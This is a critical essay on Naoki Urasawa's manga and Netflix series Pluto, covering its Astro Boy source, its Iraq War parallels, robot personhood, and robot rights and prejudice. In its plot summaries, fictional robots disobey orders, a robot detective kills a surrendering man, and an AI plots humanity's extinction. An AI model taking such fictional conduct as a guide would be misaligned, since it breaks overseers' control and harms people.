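# Robot rights, personhood and anti-robot prejudice in Naoki Urasawa's Pluto

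## What is Pluto, and what happens in it?

*Pluto* is a Japanese science fiction manga that Naoki Urasawa drew and co-wrote with Takashi Nagasaki. The magazine *Big Comic Original* ran it in 65 chapters, or "acts", from September 2003 to April 2009, and Shogakukan, the magazine's publisher, collected them in eight volumes. Viz Media published an English translation in 2009 and 2010. The story is set in a future where robots with artificial minds live among humans as colleagues, neighbours and spouses, and have legal rights that some humans want to take away. Someone is destroying the most advanced robots one by one and killing human experts on robots. Gesicht, the detective investigating the case, is also a robot and a likely victim.

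Urasawa took the outline of *Pluto* from "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a story Osamu Tezuka published in 1964 and 1965 as part of *Astro Boy*, his long-running manga for children. In October 2023 Netflix released an animated version of *Pluto* in eight episodes of about an hour, one for each volume of the manga. Toshio Kawaguchi directed it at Studio M2, with Urasawa as creative advisor. The series follows the manga's plot with small changes.

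### Tezuka's story and what Urasawa did with it

Robot rights were already a theme in Urasawa's source material, *Astro Boy*, which Tezuka began in 1952. Its hero, Atom, is a robot in the shape of a small boy. Dr Tenma, the head of Japan's Ministry of Science, builds him to replace a dead son, is dissatisfied with the copy and sells him to a circus. Tenma's successor, Ochanomizu, later discovers Atom and adopts him, as Fischer (2011) recounts in *Pluto and Doubling*. The Story Museum, a British museum of children's stories, lists discrimination against robots among the manga's darker themes and describes a long storyline in which Atom leads a revolution for equal treatment. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Pluto [tv]*, the 1960s television series included a remark that Atom cannot count as human because he is incapable of evil.

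"The Greatest Robot on Earth" is mostly about strength. A deposed dictator has a huge robot, Pluto, built to be the strongest in the world, and sends him to destroy the seven robots who might dispute the title. Atom, one of the seven, becomes convinced that he can win only by going from 100,000 horsepower to a million. Ochanomizu keeps telling everyone that greatness has nothing to do with fighting, but nobody listens. Eisenbeis (2023), in *From Astro Boy to Pluto*, points out that none of the robots has a personal stake in the fighting. In this reading, Pluto kills because he was made for it and his master orders it, and the blame belongs to the master. Atom's decency finally moves Pluto. The review blog Soliloquy in Blue (2009) finds Pluto's real greatness in the moment when Atom persuades him to help stop a volcanic explosion.

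Gesicht is a minor character in that version. Fischer notes that the English edition of Tezuka calls him Gerhardt, and that Pluto tears him apart within ten pages of his entrance. Urasawa makes him the lead, a tired, balding, middle-aged Europol investigator who is married and has bad dreams. A reader who does not know Tezuka takes him for a human until he announces "I'm a robot!" during an arrest and his left hand turns into a gas gun (volume 1, page 24).

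Baba (2007), writing while the manga was still running, observed that the change turns a story built like a tournament into a mystery. This affects how the robots come across, because a murder mystery has to show who the victims were and not just who wins. Urasawa gives the robots jobs, pasts and people who miss them, where Tezuka had given most of them only a fight scene. *New take on an old tale*, a December 2004 column in the Japan Times, made a similar point, that the robots matter for what they have done for others and for the love they receive in return.

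Tezuka had set Atom's fictional birthday on 7 April 2003, and Tezuka Productions, the company that looks after his work, wanted the manga industry to celebrate it. Urasawa asked whether any artist would dare to remake "The Greatest Robot on Earth". Editors told him to do it himself, but he refused, thinking he could not bear the pressure. Then he and an editor he had long known began to wonder what a story about Gesicht would look like, and he could not stop thinking about it. Dexerto's *Pluto creator opens up on "monumental" Astro Boy reboot* summarises the Netflix interview in which he told this story. Tezuka's son, Macoto Tezka, at first said no to the project. Burnham (2021), in *Pluto*, dates his change of mind to a meeting on 28 March 2003, where Urasawa's team presented the project in person. Tezka's condition was that Urasawa draw in his own style and not imitate Tezuka's.

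### The plot

The story turns on the seven great robots, the most advanced in the world, and on a war that ended before the first page. The United States of Thracia had accused Persia's ruler, Darius XIV, of hiding robots of mass destruction. An international team of inspectors, the Bora Survey Group, went to look. Under the royal palace they found a graveyard of broken robots, but no weapons. Thracia invaded anyway, and this was the 39th Central Asian War. Five of the seven fought in it, Atom served as a peace ambassador towards the end, and Epsilon refused to go. (SF Encyclopedia has all seven leading the invasion, which cannot be right, since Epsilon's refusal is central to his character.)

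| Robot | Home and occupation | Part in the war | Fate in the manga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mont Blanc | Switzerland, mountain guide | Fought | Dies in volume 1 |
| North No. 2 | Scotland, butler to a blind composer | Fought | Dies in volume 1 |
| Brando | Turkey, wrestler | Fought | Dies in volume 2 |
| Atom | Japan, schoolboy | Peace ambassador | Falls in volume 4, wakes in volume 7 |
| Hercules | Greece, wrestler | Fought | Dies in volume 5 |
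| Gesicht | Germany, Europol detective | Fought | Dies in volume 6 |
| Epsilon | Australia, runs a home for war orphans | Refused | Dies in volume 7 |

The manga opens with the destruction of Mont Blanc. Almost immediately afterwards, Bernard Lanke, a human who campaigned to preserve the robot laws, dies in Germany. The killer has added makeshift horns to the remains at both scenes. Gesicht takes the Lanke case and visits Brau 1589 for advice. Brau is a wrecked robot in a prison for artificial intelligences. He killed a human eight years earlier and is supposedly the only robot ever to have done so. He connects the horns with Pluto, the Roman god of the dead, and predicts that the killer will come for the rest of the seven. North No. 2 dies soon afterwards.

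Gesicht warns Brando and then travels to Japan to find Atom. When the killer murders Junichiro Tasaki, the author of the International Robot Laws, Atom notices that Lanke and Tasaki had both served on the Bora Survey Group. The two series of murders, one of robots and one of the human inspectors, both lead back to Persia. Brando fights the killer and signals to the others that he has won. Hercules pays for a search, which finds only Brando's severed arms, set on a rock like horns.

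Meanwhile Gesicht has begun to doubt his own mind. In Act 13 he tries to book a holiday in Japan and learns that he already booked one two years ago and cancelled it. Neither he nor his wife remembers this. They remember a trip to Spain and have photographs of it. His superiors at Europol had rewritten both their memories to hide the fact that Gesicht had killed a man, which the robot laws absolutely forbid. The man had kidnapped and murdered Gesicht's robot son. The dead man's brother, Adolf Haas, belongs to KR, a secret group that wants to abolish robots' legal rights. Haas learns that Gesicht was the killer and wants revenge. KR then decides that Haas has become a danger to its plans and tries to assassinate him, and Europol assigns Gesicht to guard him.

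Ochanomizu was also in the Bora Survey Group, and in volume 4 an attempt to blackmail him ends with Atom fighting Pluto and losing. Atom's body survives, but nobody can wake him. Hercules dies in the next volume. Gesicht, badly damaged from protecting Haas, follows the trail to Sahad, a gentle robot who had been working on ways to turn Persia's desert into farmland. Sahad's maker was Professor Abullah, the head of Persia's Ministry of Science, who lost his family in the war and afterwards created Pluto by moving Sahad's mind into a giant fighting body. Gesicht tracks Pluto down and overpowers him, but refuses Europol's order to destroy him. Shortly afterwards, a robot child acting for Abullah kills Gesicht. Fischer thinks the narrative never quite recovers from losing him.

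Epsilon is now the only one of the seven still active. He too defeats Pluto and lets him live. When they meet again, Pluto begs Epsilon to kill him, and Epsilon dies because he hesitates. His last act is to send Atom a transmission about a robot named Bora, a much bigger threat than Pluto.

Tenma's method for reviving Atom comes from an earlier experiment. Before the war, he and Abullah built a robot with what they took to be a perfect artificial mind and loaded it with the personality of every person on Earth (six billion in the manga, 9.9 billion in the series). It never woke because it could not settle on one of them. Then Abullah died in the invasion, and his dying hatred woke the robot, which believed that it was Abullah, alive and patched together with artificial parts. This robot created Pluto and directs the murders. Tenma concludes that Atom needs a similar jolt. Gesicht's widow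 has given him her husband's memory chip, the removable part that holds everything a robot remembers, and he puts its contents into Atom.

Tenma and Ochanomizu both fear that Atom will wake up full of rage. At first he frightens them by covering the walls with the formula for a doomsday bomb. But then he stops to lift a snail out of harm's way (volume 8, page 47), as he did when Gesicht first saw him in Act 7, and Ochanomizu knows he is all right. The memory chip held Gesicht's grief and anger, but also the conviction he died with, that "nothing comes of hatred".

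In the last volume, Abullah moves his mind into Bora and plants a bomb in the enormous volcano beneath Thracia's Eden National Park, where an eruption would be enough to wipe out humanity. Atom flies there and fights Pluto until the two make peace. They cannot disarm the bomb, so Pluto throws Atom clear and freezes the eruption, and dies doing so. In the series, Thracia's supercomputer, Dr Roosevelt, who speaks through a teddy bear, has been hoping for the eruption all along, since it would kill all organic life and leave only robots. Brau 1589 escapes from prison and kills Roosevelt.

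### The invasion of Iraq

Readers of *Big Comic Original* in 2003 would have easily recognised Thracia as the United States. The United States and its allies had invaded Iraq on 20 March of that year, claiming that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction, which they never found. Urasawa met Macoto Tezka eight days later, and the first act appeared in September. Fischer matches Thracia to the United States, Persia to Iraq, the Bora Survey Group to the United Nations inspectors, and "robots of mass destruction" (volume 2, page 59) to the weapons. He also reads the manga as an angry book that treats the American case for war as a lie and shows the children who died because of it. The correspondences are clear, but Fischer infers the anger from what Urasawa drew. The inference is fair, since in volume 2 a distraught Persian father confronts Gesicht, who is there as a soldier in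 the "Peace-Keeping" force.

*Agitasi Sebelum Invasi* (2026), a feature in the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos, interprets *Pluto* as a criticism of war propaganda in general and of how readily people believe a lie they hear often enough.

Two of Urasawa's departures from the real war affect how the story treats robots. First, robots of mass destruction do exist in the story, on the invaders' side. Baba stresses that the high-performance robots were military weapons, and reads this as an undertone of the whole story. Governments that let robots work, marry and raise children also sent five of the seven to Persia, where they destroyed thousands of other robots and came home traumatised. According to SF Encyclopedia, Thracia's president wants all seven dead because he considers them foreign weapons of mass destruction that threaten his country. Second, the villain, Abullah, is a casualty of the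 invasion. So is Sahad, whose new crops the invading army destroyed. The heaps of broken robots that looked suspicious to the inspectors were failed attempts to build a machine that would make the desert green.

### What Urasawa has said about it

Urasawa credits Tezuka with the theme. He told the *Daily Yomiuri* in 2009 that "The Greatest Robot on Earth" was about "the emptiness of war", not a righteous robot beating bad ones. He read it at about the age of four and felt that someone had told him a story meant for adults. He rejects the common description of *Pluto* as a dark take on a children's classic. In a 2019 interview that Popverse quotes in *Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy is much darker and "deeper"*, he said it was a misconception that Tezuka was light-hearted, and blamed the adaptations, which had made the work "very wholesome and safe". He argued that anyone who adapts Tezuka properly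 will end up with something very dark.

Those adaptations mostly support his view. Eisenbeis compared the animated versions with the manga and found that the 1963 version gave the dictator comic pratfalls and dropped both Atom's hunger for more power and Epsilon's struggle over whether he may kill Pluto by underhand means. In an interview excerpted on Five Books' *Books by Naoki Urasawa*, the novelist Ada Palmer adds a historical reason for the underlying seriousness, which is that Tezuka started out when Japanese and American censors kept writers from discussing the war that had just ended. That helps explain *Astro Boy* as a whole better than it explains this story, which he drew twelve years after the occupation ended.

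Urasawa overstates it when he says that "The Greatest Robot on Earth" was never meant for children. It ran in a boys' magazine, and The Japan Times describes its simple language and plentiful comic relief alongside the sorrow. He is more candid at the back of volume 1 of Pluto, where he recalls rereading the story before starting work. Scenes he remembered were different or missing, and he realised that he'd had his own version of it in mind.

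## How does Pluto show its robots as persons?

In *Pluto*, Urasawa gives most of his robots a family or some work they love and then takes it away, so the reader gets to know them largely through what they lose. No character sets out to prove that robots are persons. Burnham notes that a robot's appearance follows its social standing, so the most advanced robots could pass for people while servants look like machines. The first robot to grieve in the manga is one of the machine-like ones.

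### Robby's widow and Helena

In Act 1, Gesicht arrests a man who has beaten a police robot called Robby to death, and then tells Robby's wife that her husband is dead. Her metal face cannot move. As she tries to take in the news, she remembers a little boy who cried for days after his dog died, and says that she now understands how he felt. Gesicht offers to erase part of her data, but she refuses.

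The scene works because the wife's face never changes. *Haunting Pluto* (2008), a blogger's essay for a class on comic books, describes how Urasawa repeats the expressionless face until "we somehow see it as sad". Readers have to imagine her grief from her words alone. Savannah Thorneberry, who discusses the Netflix version in *Pluto: Exploring Robotics Law Through the Lens of Science Fiction*, describes the wife as "on the verge of tears". The animators may have softened the scene, or Thorneberry may, like readers of the manga, have seen an expression that wasn't there. Later in the same episode, Gesicht is visibly angry to find Robby's remains thrown in the rubbish, where a human collector calls them junk. The story strongly hints that the widow is also the domestic robot in the house of Adolf Haas, the KR member, and that her loss has begun to make her malfunction.

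Her refusal is more painful for her than it would be for a human. Baba quotes a conversation in which a scientist tells Gesicht that forgetting is a convenience humans have, because nobody could live with all their bitter memories piled up. A robot's memories stay clear indefinitely unless someone erases them. Robby's widow keeps hers knowing that the worst of her grief won't fade with time the way a human widow can expect hers to.

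Helena makes the same choice in volume 6. Two months after Gesicht's murder, she travels to Tokyo with Professor Hoffman, who built him, and pretends to enjoy the sights. Hoffman tells Ochanomizu privately that he offered to erase some of her memory, but that she "didn't want to lose a single memory of him". Fischer reads Gesicht's offer to the widow as foreshadowing this scene, with Helena now in the widow's place. He also sees that earlier offer as an allusion to what Europol had done to Gesicht's own memory.

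Hoffman reports that Helena keeps her painful memories because they are of her husband. A review of volume 8 in The Slings & Arrows, a guide to graphic novels, suggests that the robots keep such memories to understand what humans feel, but this makes the two widows sound more detached than Helena's reason does. Robots also don't always get to choose which memories they keep. Europol rewrote Gesicht's and Helena's without asking them.

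Act 47, "Real Tears", closes the volume. Helena meets Tenma alone, gives him Gesicht's memory chip and finally breaks down. In The Review Geek's recap, Tenma tells her that she can try imitating human emotion, and she then cries in his arms. Tenma weeps too. The review blog Lost in Anime leaves open whether his tears are for Tobio, the son he lost, or for Atom, the robot he built to replace him, and notes that he once could not cry for either.

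### Gesicht and Helena's son

Urasawa invented Gesicht's marriage, which according to Baba brings in an affection that Tezuka's original lacked. The marriage is ordinary, and much of what we see of it concerns a holiday. When Gesicht tries to book one in Act 3, the travel agent asks whether he and his wife are both robots. Gesicht asks if that is a problem. The agent explains that many more robots are travelling these days and adds, "I'm a robot too" (volume 1, page 66). Park (2019), in *Futuristic Reflection on the Aftermath of Humanity*, cites the exchange to show that robots and humans have become almost impossible to tell apart. This is true for the reader, but the agent can evidently tell the difference.

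Gesicht and Helena had adopted the robot boy whose murder Gesicht avenged. Europol then erased his memory of this, so he spends much of the story grieving for a son he doesn't know he had. The grief comes out in his dreams. Fischer analyzes a fever dream in Act 28 (volume 4, page 103) in which Gesicht sees the death of Tobio and the activation of Atom. Helena also appears, for no obvious reason, and says a line about their child that only makes sense after a later flashback. Atom turns into the dead boy, and the Persian father who confronted Gesicht during the war appears too.

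A bomb dropped by the peacekeeping forces had killed that father's sleeping child. When he screamed at Gesicht in agony, Gesicht replied, stone-faced, "I'm a robot." Anime News Network's reviewer takes this as an excuse, as if Gesicht could not be expected to understand a man so unlike himself. The excuse is hard to accept once we know that Gesicht reacted to his own son's murder much as a human father might have, and worse than many would.

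Gesicht's memories of his son also contribute to his death. In the series, after sparing Pluto, he phones Helena, suggests that they finally go to Japan and adopt a child, and tells her she would make a great mother. According to The Review Geek, viewers learn only afterwards that she has already been one. Gesicht buys her flowers and then meets Ali, a robot child he knows from Persia, who reminds him of his son. The memories overwhelm him, and Ali shoots him. When Helena goes to Japan with Hoffman, she visits a place that Gesicht had booked for the couple.

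### North No. 2 and the composer

Acts 4 to 6 form an almost self-contained story about North No. 2, a war machine with six armed limbs. After the war he becomes butler to Paul Duncan, a famous blind composer who lives in a Scottish castle. In the series, North keeps his body under a cloak even though the only other person in the house cannot see it. Thorneberry takes this as a sign that North is ashamed of what he was built for.

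North wants to learn the piano. Duncan shouts at him that the instrument is not for "a weapon of mass destruction" (volume 1, page 109) and that "your kind can't make music" (page 116). Duncan believes that machines have data instead of a musician's true feelings, and for much the same reason he ignores the electronic instruments that fill his house. He also cannot work out the missing part of a song. He keeps banging the piano with his fist, and at one point he is about to take an axe to it.

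Peter Wilkins, in *Pluto: Robots and Aesthetic Experience* (2012), compares Duncan's outbursts to racism. Racists, he argues, define "human" to exclude some people, which makes it acceptable to use or abuse them, and then conclude that nothing those people make can be art. Wilkins points out that the drawings contradict Duncan, since he hits his instrument although he is supposedly the one with true feelings, while North, a weapon, plays it delicately. In three panels on page 129, North's hands move over the keys among musical notes as parts of shattered machines tumble past. Wilkins thinks we can't tell from the panels whether the music is bringing the memories back or helping North work through them. He compares the process to Freud's account of how dreams rework experience, and he answers anyone who scoffs at the idea of war machines making art by pointing to the soldier poets Wilfred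 Owen and Siegfried Sassoon.

Duncan repeatedly asks North how many robots he killed. North eventually answers that he killed tens of thousands of "my own kind" and that every killing plays over and over in his artificial brain (page 145). He has nightmares about the killings, and Duncan had not known that robots could have nightmares. North also looks into Duncan's past against his orders, and corrects a false memory Duncan has of his mother. In the end Duncan warms to him. But then Pluto arrives, and North, who had wanted nothing more to do with war, goes out to fight him and dies, leaving Duncan alone again.

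The story of a damaged soldier who wins over a bitter employer is an old one. *Haunting Pluto* calls it "highly clichéd" at first glance, but its writer still blinked back tears. The essay credits this mostly to the art, which draws the writer back in whenever the plot pushes too openly for a reaction, and partly to the hollowness of North's words. Duncan's change of mind is more interesting. He lives with North long enough that his theory of music stops mattering to him, though nobody refutes it or shows him the feeling inside the machine.

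Hercules carries a similar burden. He tells Gesicht that he learned what it was to intend to kill when he saw the mountains of robot corpses in Persia. Baba connects this to the sympathy Hercules begins to feel for others, which leaves him unable to destroy his opponents.

Critics disagree about how Urasawa gets readers to care about the robots. Seth Hahne, who runs the review site Good OK Bad, credits him with making them worthy of compassion without ever letting readers forget that they are not human. Hahne adds that a story can easily raise the question of artificial personhood, but Urasawa also gives readers a reason to care about the answer. Baba thinks the robots have in effect become human by acquiring emotional reactions, so that readers project their own minds onto them. Hahne's description better fits Robby's widow, whose face has no recognisably human features, while Baba's better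 fits Gesicht, whom many readers will have taken for a man at first.

### Robots who raise human children

Brando, the Turkish wrestler, and his robot wife have five human children. He is devoted to them and makes his sacrifices for them. When he confronts Pluto, he means to send the other great robots information about the enemy, but according to the fan wiki TV Tropes, he transmits pictures of his family instead. TV Tropes lists this as a senseless sacrifice, and the pictures were useless as reconnaissance, but a reader learns more about Brando from them than from any of his fights.

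Baba finds something painful in the robots' attachment to family. He suggests that they imitate human life in the hope of becoming more human, and that a family gives them continuity by linking isolated individuals to each other and to the future. He also argues that a robot needs something like a growing child to have any sense of time passing. Baba published this in early 2007, before the manga had revealed the whole story of Gesicht's son, so his point about clinging to life looks rather prescient. His reading seems less apt for Brando, since nothing in Brando's scenes suggests that he is raising five children to practise being human.

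Epsilon refused to fight in the war but afterwards helped deal with the remains of the robots who fell in it. One of the orphans in his home is Wassily, a boy so traumatised that he keeps repeating the word "Bora". In the sixth episode of the series, Abullah meets Epsilon at a funeral and sees the children flock to him. Abullah says he lost his own family in the war and would like to rebuild Persia with more robots like Epsilon.

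In volume 7 Abullah uses Epsilon's attachment to the children against him by sending a man to fetch Wassily from foster care. Epsilon goes after them, meets Pluto for the second time and dies saving the boy. Hercules had come to respect Epsilon's refusal to fight, even though he could not have made the same choice.

### Robots as the children of humans

Robots in *Pluto* are also sons and daughters, and some of their parents treat them terribly. In Urasawa's version of the story, Tenma rejects Atom over a quiet dinner, which Fischer places in Act 39 (volume 5, pages 148 to 170). Atom, who has only recently come to life, tells his father that he has cleaned his room and that he found a really cool picture of a butterfly in a book about insects. He enjoys his food. Tenma goes on cutting his meat and objects that Tobio never cleaned his room, had no interest in butterflies and did not like that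 food.

Tezuka had written almost the opposite scene, in which Atom disappoints Tenma by preferring geometric cubes to flowers because he lacks a human sense of beauty. Urasawa's Atom has that sense and is a more agreeable child than Tobio was. Tenma then recalls that he was always scolding his son and that Tobio hated him, so an accurate copy would hate him too. No robot could pass this test, because one that loved Tenma would be a bad copy of Tobio.

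Fischer observes that the human at the table is the one who behaves like an emotionless machine. He argues that Tenma would have gained a loving son if he had stopped measuring Atom against Tobio, and that both Tezuka and Urasawa think a copy can sometimes be better than its original. Fischer notes that this view is somewhat self-serving for Urasawa, who is redrawing a classic.

In the sixth episode, Gesicht finds people who remember Sahad as a kind and excellent student who named his tulips. Sahad was trying to breed flowers that could survive in the desert, and he called the only one that lived Pluto. When he hears that his father, Abullah, has died in the war, he hurries home to Persia and is overjoyed to find him alive. Abullah takes him to an underground laboratory and says they must have revenge. Sahad begs him to stop, because revenge only produces more hatred, but Abullah puts Sahad's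 mind into Pluto's fighting body anyway. When Gesicht later has Pluto at his mercy, he calls him Sahad, tells him that his father doesn't love him, and hears him crying.

Fischer links Tenma, Abullah and Gesicht, who each lose a child and do harm because of that loss. Fischer also connects Gesicht with Sahad through flowers. Gesicht's false holiday photographs show him and Helena in fields of sunflowers, part of the comforting memories that Europol invented to hide the killing. Sahad keeps painting flowers after he becomes Pluto, and they recall his life before Abullah rebuilt him.

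Park concludes from Gesicht's capacity for love and forgiveness that robots have become "the new humanity", a phrase borrowed from the comics critic Jeffrey Gustafson, and are physically and ethically superior to the old one. Several characters are evidence against this. The being who sacrifices Sahad is a robot, although he believes he is the human Abullah, and Dr Roosevelt is a machine with no visible conscience. Among the humans, Ochanomizu gives Atom a home after Tenma has discarded him, and in Act 24 he spends his day off trying to repair an obsolete robot dog. He fails, but it plainly matters to him. Fischer's more modest claim, that the line between humans and robots is permeable, accounts for all these characters, since parental love and cruelty appear on both sides of it.

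### Do the women only nurture?

An otherwise glowing review of the series in The Conversation criticizes its dated gender roles. According to the review, no female character, human or robot, plays an important part, and they all stay behind to nurture and support more capable male partners.

Helena is important to the plot because Atom would not wake up without the memory chip she hands to Tenma. She also refuses an easy way out of her grief. But nearly everything she does concerns Gesicht. She waits for him while he is alive, and after his death her main contribution is to deliver his mind to another male robot.

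Uran, Atom's younger sister, fits the complaint less well, because she has no male partner and does not stay behind. Ochanomizu built her to sense strong emotions in humans, animals and robots, and she goes looking for whoever is in distress. In Acts 21 to 23 this leads her to the robot Sahad, who is living in a temporary body as a vagrant in a Tokyo park, where he paints abstract flowers and makes real ones grow. She befriends him while the investigators are still hunting a monster. She grieves deeply when Atom dies, and Lost in Anime singles out the scene in the fifth episode where she has become quiet and withdrawn.

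The Conversation is wrong that no female character matters, but largely right about their nurturing roles. Uran's special power is sympathy, and Brando's wife, Robby's widow and Helena all appear chiefly as wives. None of the seven great robots is female. *Pluto* values care above almost everything else, but Urasawa still gives his male robots more ways of being a person than he gives the women. Epsilon and Brando are devoted parents who also get to fight, refuse to fight, and have careers.

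## What rights do the robots have, and who wants to take them away?

Abullah's victims include Tasaki, who wrote the International Robot Laws, and Lanke, who campaigned to keep them. He wants the victims dead because of their shared past in the Bora Survey Group, which Anime News Network points out, but Tasaki and Lanke's work makes their murders look at first like an attack on robot rights. Jamie Sutcliffe's *Robot Rights and Android Dreams* (ArtReview, 2023) describes the victims as activists who had helped to secure the robots' liberty. The people who want to abolish robots' rights belong to KR, which has its own plans and its own victims.

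### What the laws grant and forbid

Readers have to infer most of the laws from the characters' lives. Robots can own property and live more or less as citizens, according to a reader's review on Waifora. Brando adopted his five children through what The Review Geek calls the Robot Adoption System. Park notes that there are robot judges and that children learn robot history at school (volume 3). In Act 20, television presenters discuss robot jurors who will judge human crimes, and one thinks robots are more impartial than any human. These roles go well beyond toleration because they give robots power over humans.

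In return, robots must not harm humans. Both the law and their programming forbid it, and TV Tropes mentions a built-in device that helps enforce the ban by dampening a robot's emotions. According to SF Encyclopedia, the programming makes it easier for humans to accept robots.

Thorneberry says the International Robot Laws align with the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov devised for his fiction. Park traces the ban on injuring humans to Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941) and the full set of three to "Runaround" (1942). Singer (2009) lists the three laws in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would conflict with either of the other two. Asimov later added a law that takes priority over all three and forbids robots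 to harm humanity as a whole or let it come to harm.

Asimov's ban on injuring humans has a clear counterpart in *Pluto*, but the duty to rescue them doesn't seem to, because robots with that duty could hardly have taken part in an invasion that killed so many people. The robots also don't have to obey. Epsilon refuses to go to war, North No. 2 keeps playing the piano after Duncan tells him to stop, and Gesicht refuses Europol's order to destroy Pluto. According to Lost in Anime, Epsilon was severely punished for refusing, but a robot built to Asimov's specifications couldn't have refused at all unless he thought that obeying would harm a human.

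Asimov's laws also give robots nothing in return. A blogger at Rad Geek People's Daily argues that the laws produce sensitive, intelligent beings whose own minds make them perfect slaves, with no hope of revolt or emancipation. Baba thinks the laws reflect a view of machines as convenient tools for humans, and that the society in *Pluto* has moved beyond this view. It has, but robots are still less protected than humans. No built-in mechanism stops humans from killing robots, and a human kills Robby in the first act.

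### Equal on paper

The murdered Tasaki had drafted the first laws to make robots full citizens, according to The Slings & Arrows' account of volume 3. The encyclopedia article *Pluto (manga)* describes the International Robot Laws as granting robots equal rights, but SF Encyclopedia writes that humans largely accept robots "though not quite as equals". These accounts are compatible if the first two describe the law and the last describes how humans behave.

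Gesicht hunted down the drug addict who had killed Robby, a police robot, so Robby's death mattered to the police much as any officer's would. But once the crime lab had no more use for his body, it was thrown out with the rubbish. It is hard to imagine a police force doing this with a human officer's body. Astro Boy Online's *PLUTO 001* recounts that Gesicht took Robby's memory chip to his widow himself (Act 2).

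Atom faces pettier prejudice in volume 2. While he helps the Tokyo police investigate Tasaki's murder, Superintendent Tawashi constantly insults him for being a robot, as Burnham notes.

Some buildings also have separate entrances for humans and non-humans. A reader of the blog Lost in Anime pointed out that these are security gates and that a robot would set off the alarm at the human one. The blog had taken them for bathrooms, which would make them an obvious reference to racial segregation. As security gates, they have a practical purpose, but they don't work very well. TV Tropes describes a guard who tries to direct Atom and Uran to the human entrance until they correct him, while Abullah, a robot who believes he is human, walks straight through it.

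Since killing a human, the robot Brau 1589 has lain in the basement of the Artificial Intelligence Correctional Facility with an electrified spear through his body. According to TV Tropes, the authorities built the prison around the place where he lay, with checkpoints and concrete barriers. Brau finds the barricade funny, and tells Gesicht that despite their high-tech security, the humans are terrified without "silly precautions like this" (volume 1, page 75). Park takes the scene as evidence of how much humans fear the beings they have made.

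Matt S., in *Manga review*, calls the treatment of Brau, a robot imprisoned for murder, a horror far beyond anything a human would suffer for the same crime. Some of the security is reasonable, since Brau gives off magnetic waves that have already killed four robots. But the authorities are holding him to study him, not to make him serve a sentence. They examined him and found no defect, and according to TV Tropes, they have kept him alive because they are still looking for one.

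### What Europol did to Gesicht

About three years before the story begins, Adolf Haas's older brother was kidnapping and killing robot children. Loveridge, in *Pluto Episodes 4-5*, calls him a serial killer and argues that we should see him simply as a child murderer, since it makes no difference that the children were mechanical. One of his victims was the boy Gesicht and Helena had adopted. Gesicht caught up with the brother and killed him, although he was unarmed and surrendering.

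Gesicht's killing of a human would be a crime for a human officer too. A human court might show some mercy to a father who had just lost his son, but a robot who kills a human breaks an absolute ban. Brau is in prison for breaking it, and Fischer considers him the most obvious of Gesicht's many doubles in the manga. Gesicht kept his job, but his superiors treated him as expensive equipment that had developed a fault. They had made a "huge investment" in him (volume 2, page 153) and wanted to keep him in service, so they erased his memories of the killing and of his son.

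A citizen who kills someone can expect the state to charge him, and can then defend himself. Europol's decision to erase Gesicht's memory spared him a punishment, possibly one as terrible as Brau's, but also took away his chance to answer for what he had done or even know about it. Lost in Anime calls the erasure the most fundamental violation of his rights as a sentient being. In the third episode, Gesicht tells Hoffman that he suspects someone has tampered with his memory, and Hoffman confronts Schelling, Europol's director. Loveridge, in *Pluto Episode 3*, sums up Schelling's answer as "Yes, and stop asking questions about it."

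Europol's treatment of Helena is even harder to defend. She had killed nobody, and Europol altered her mind only because she too remembered the boy. By the time she tells Hoffman that she doesn't want to lose a single memory of her husband, she has already lost her memories of their son. According to TV Tropes, Atom, who knows about the boy from Gesicht's memory chip, lies to her about the gap to spare her the pain. She sees through the lie and accepts it as a kindness, but Atom has still decided for her what she should know about her own child.

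The erasure also harmed humans. The authorities kept the brother's body for three years and did not tell his family how he had died. There was no trial because, as far as Europol was concerned, there had been no crime. Haas had to find out for himself that a police officer had killed his brother.

Meanwhile Gesicht went back to work, where he made decisions about other people's lives. He pieces the truth together gradually. Brau reads the killing in his memory in Act 15, when the two exchange memories, and by the fifth episode of the series Gesicht knows that he killed out of hatred. TV Tropes points out that when Haas's wife says a robot couldn't have killed her brother-in-law out of hatred, the scene cuts to Brau telling Gesicht that he could and did. Brau is right, so the killing was a murder, and Europol owed Gesicht and the dead man's family a trial. If Haas's wife were right, Gesicht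 would have malfunctioned, and it might make sense to repair him.

According to TV Tropes, Gesicht quits Europol shortly before his death, so he can resign, unlike a piece of equipment. In practice, though, Europol treats him as an officer while he is useful and as its property when he becomes an embarrassment, and his rights as a citizen don't protect him from this change.

### KR and Adolf Haas

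According to Waifora, KR wants robots to be servants again, and Loveridge thinks some members would go further and eliminate them. KR's members are certain that humans are superior. In volumes 3 and 4 they meet in white robes and pointed hoods, which Burnham traces to the Ku Klux Klan. In the series they also give Nazi salutes in Germany, and the name Adolf is another obvious reference to Nazism.

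KR's methods range from propaganda to murder. It has assassinated the world's first robot judge, and Anime Rants' *Pluto thoughts on episodes 3 and 4* (2023) describes its members inciting others to attack robots. When KR learns that Gesicht killed Haas's brother, it plans to expose him in the media and turn the public against all robots. TV Tropes notes that even KR's members are horrified by what the brother did to robot children, though they are happy to use his death. The accusation is true, which is the worst part for supporters of robot rights. A robot police officer killed an unarmed man, and the authorities hid it. If Europol had put Gesicht on trial, KR would have had nothing to reveal.

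The manga introduces Haas in Acts 17 to 20. He has a wife and a son, and in the series they live in an enclave of traditional houses surrounded by skyscrapers. When he was a boy, his father was one of many people who lost their jobs to the first wave of robot labour. The father stole a football for his sons, and a robot caught him. He never found work again, turned to petty crime and eventually died, and Haas's brother became a criminal too. Haas blames robots for ruining his family. Then he discovers that a robot also killed his brother, apparently with ammunition made of zeronium, the same rare alloy as Gesicht's body.

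Loveridge compares Haas's resentment with that of the Luddites, English textile workers who started smashing machines in 1811 as new technology drove them into poverty. Loveridge argues that the factory owners were to blame, not the tools. Haas's anger is similarly misdirected, since robots didn't decide to replace his father, and it is worse because these machines have families. Loveridge still takes the injustice seriously, and sees Haas's bigotry as a misguided indictment of a system that let his father become obsolete.

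Haas gets an illegal weapon and sets out to kill Gesicht, but can't bring himself to do it. By then KR has other plans for Gesicht and has ordered Haas's death if he gets in the way. After the first attempt on Haas's life, in volume 4, Europol takes Gesicht off the Pluto case and sends him to guard Haas and his family. Europol knows that Gesicht killed Haas's brother, and evidently trusts its erasure of Gesicht's memory enough to put them in the same house.

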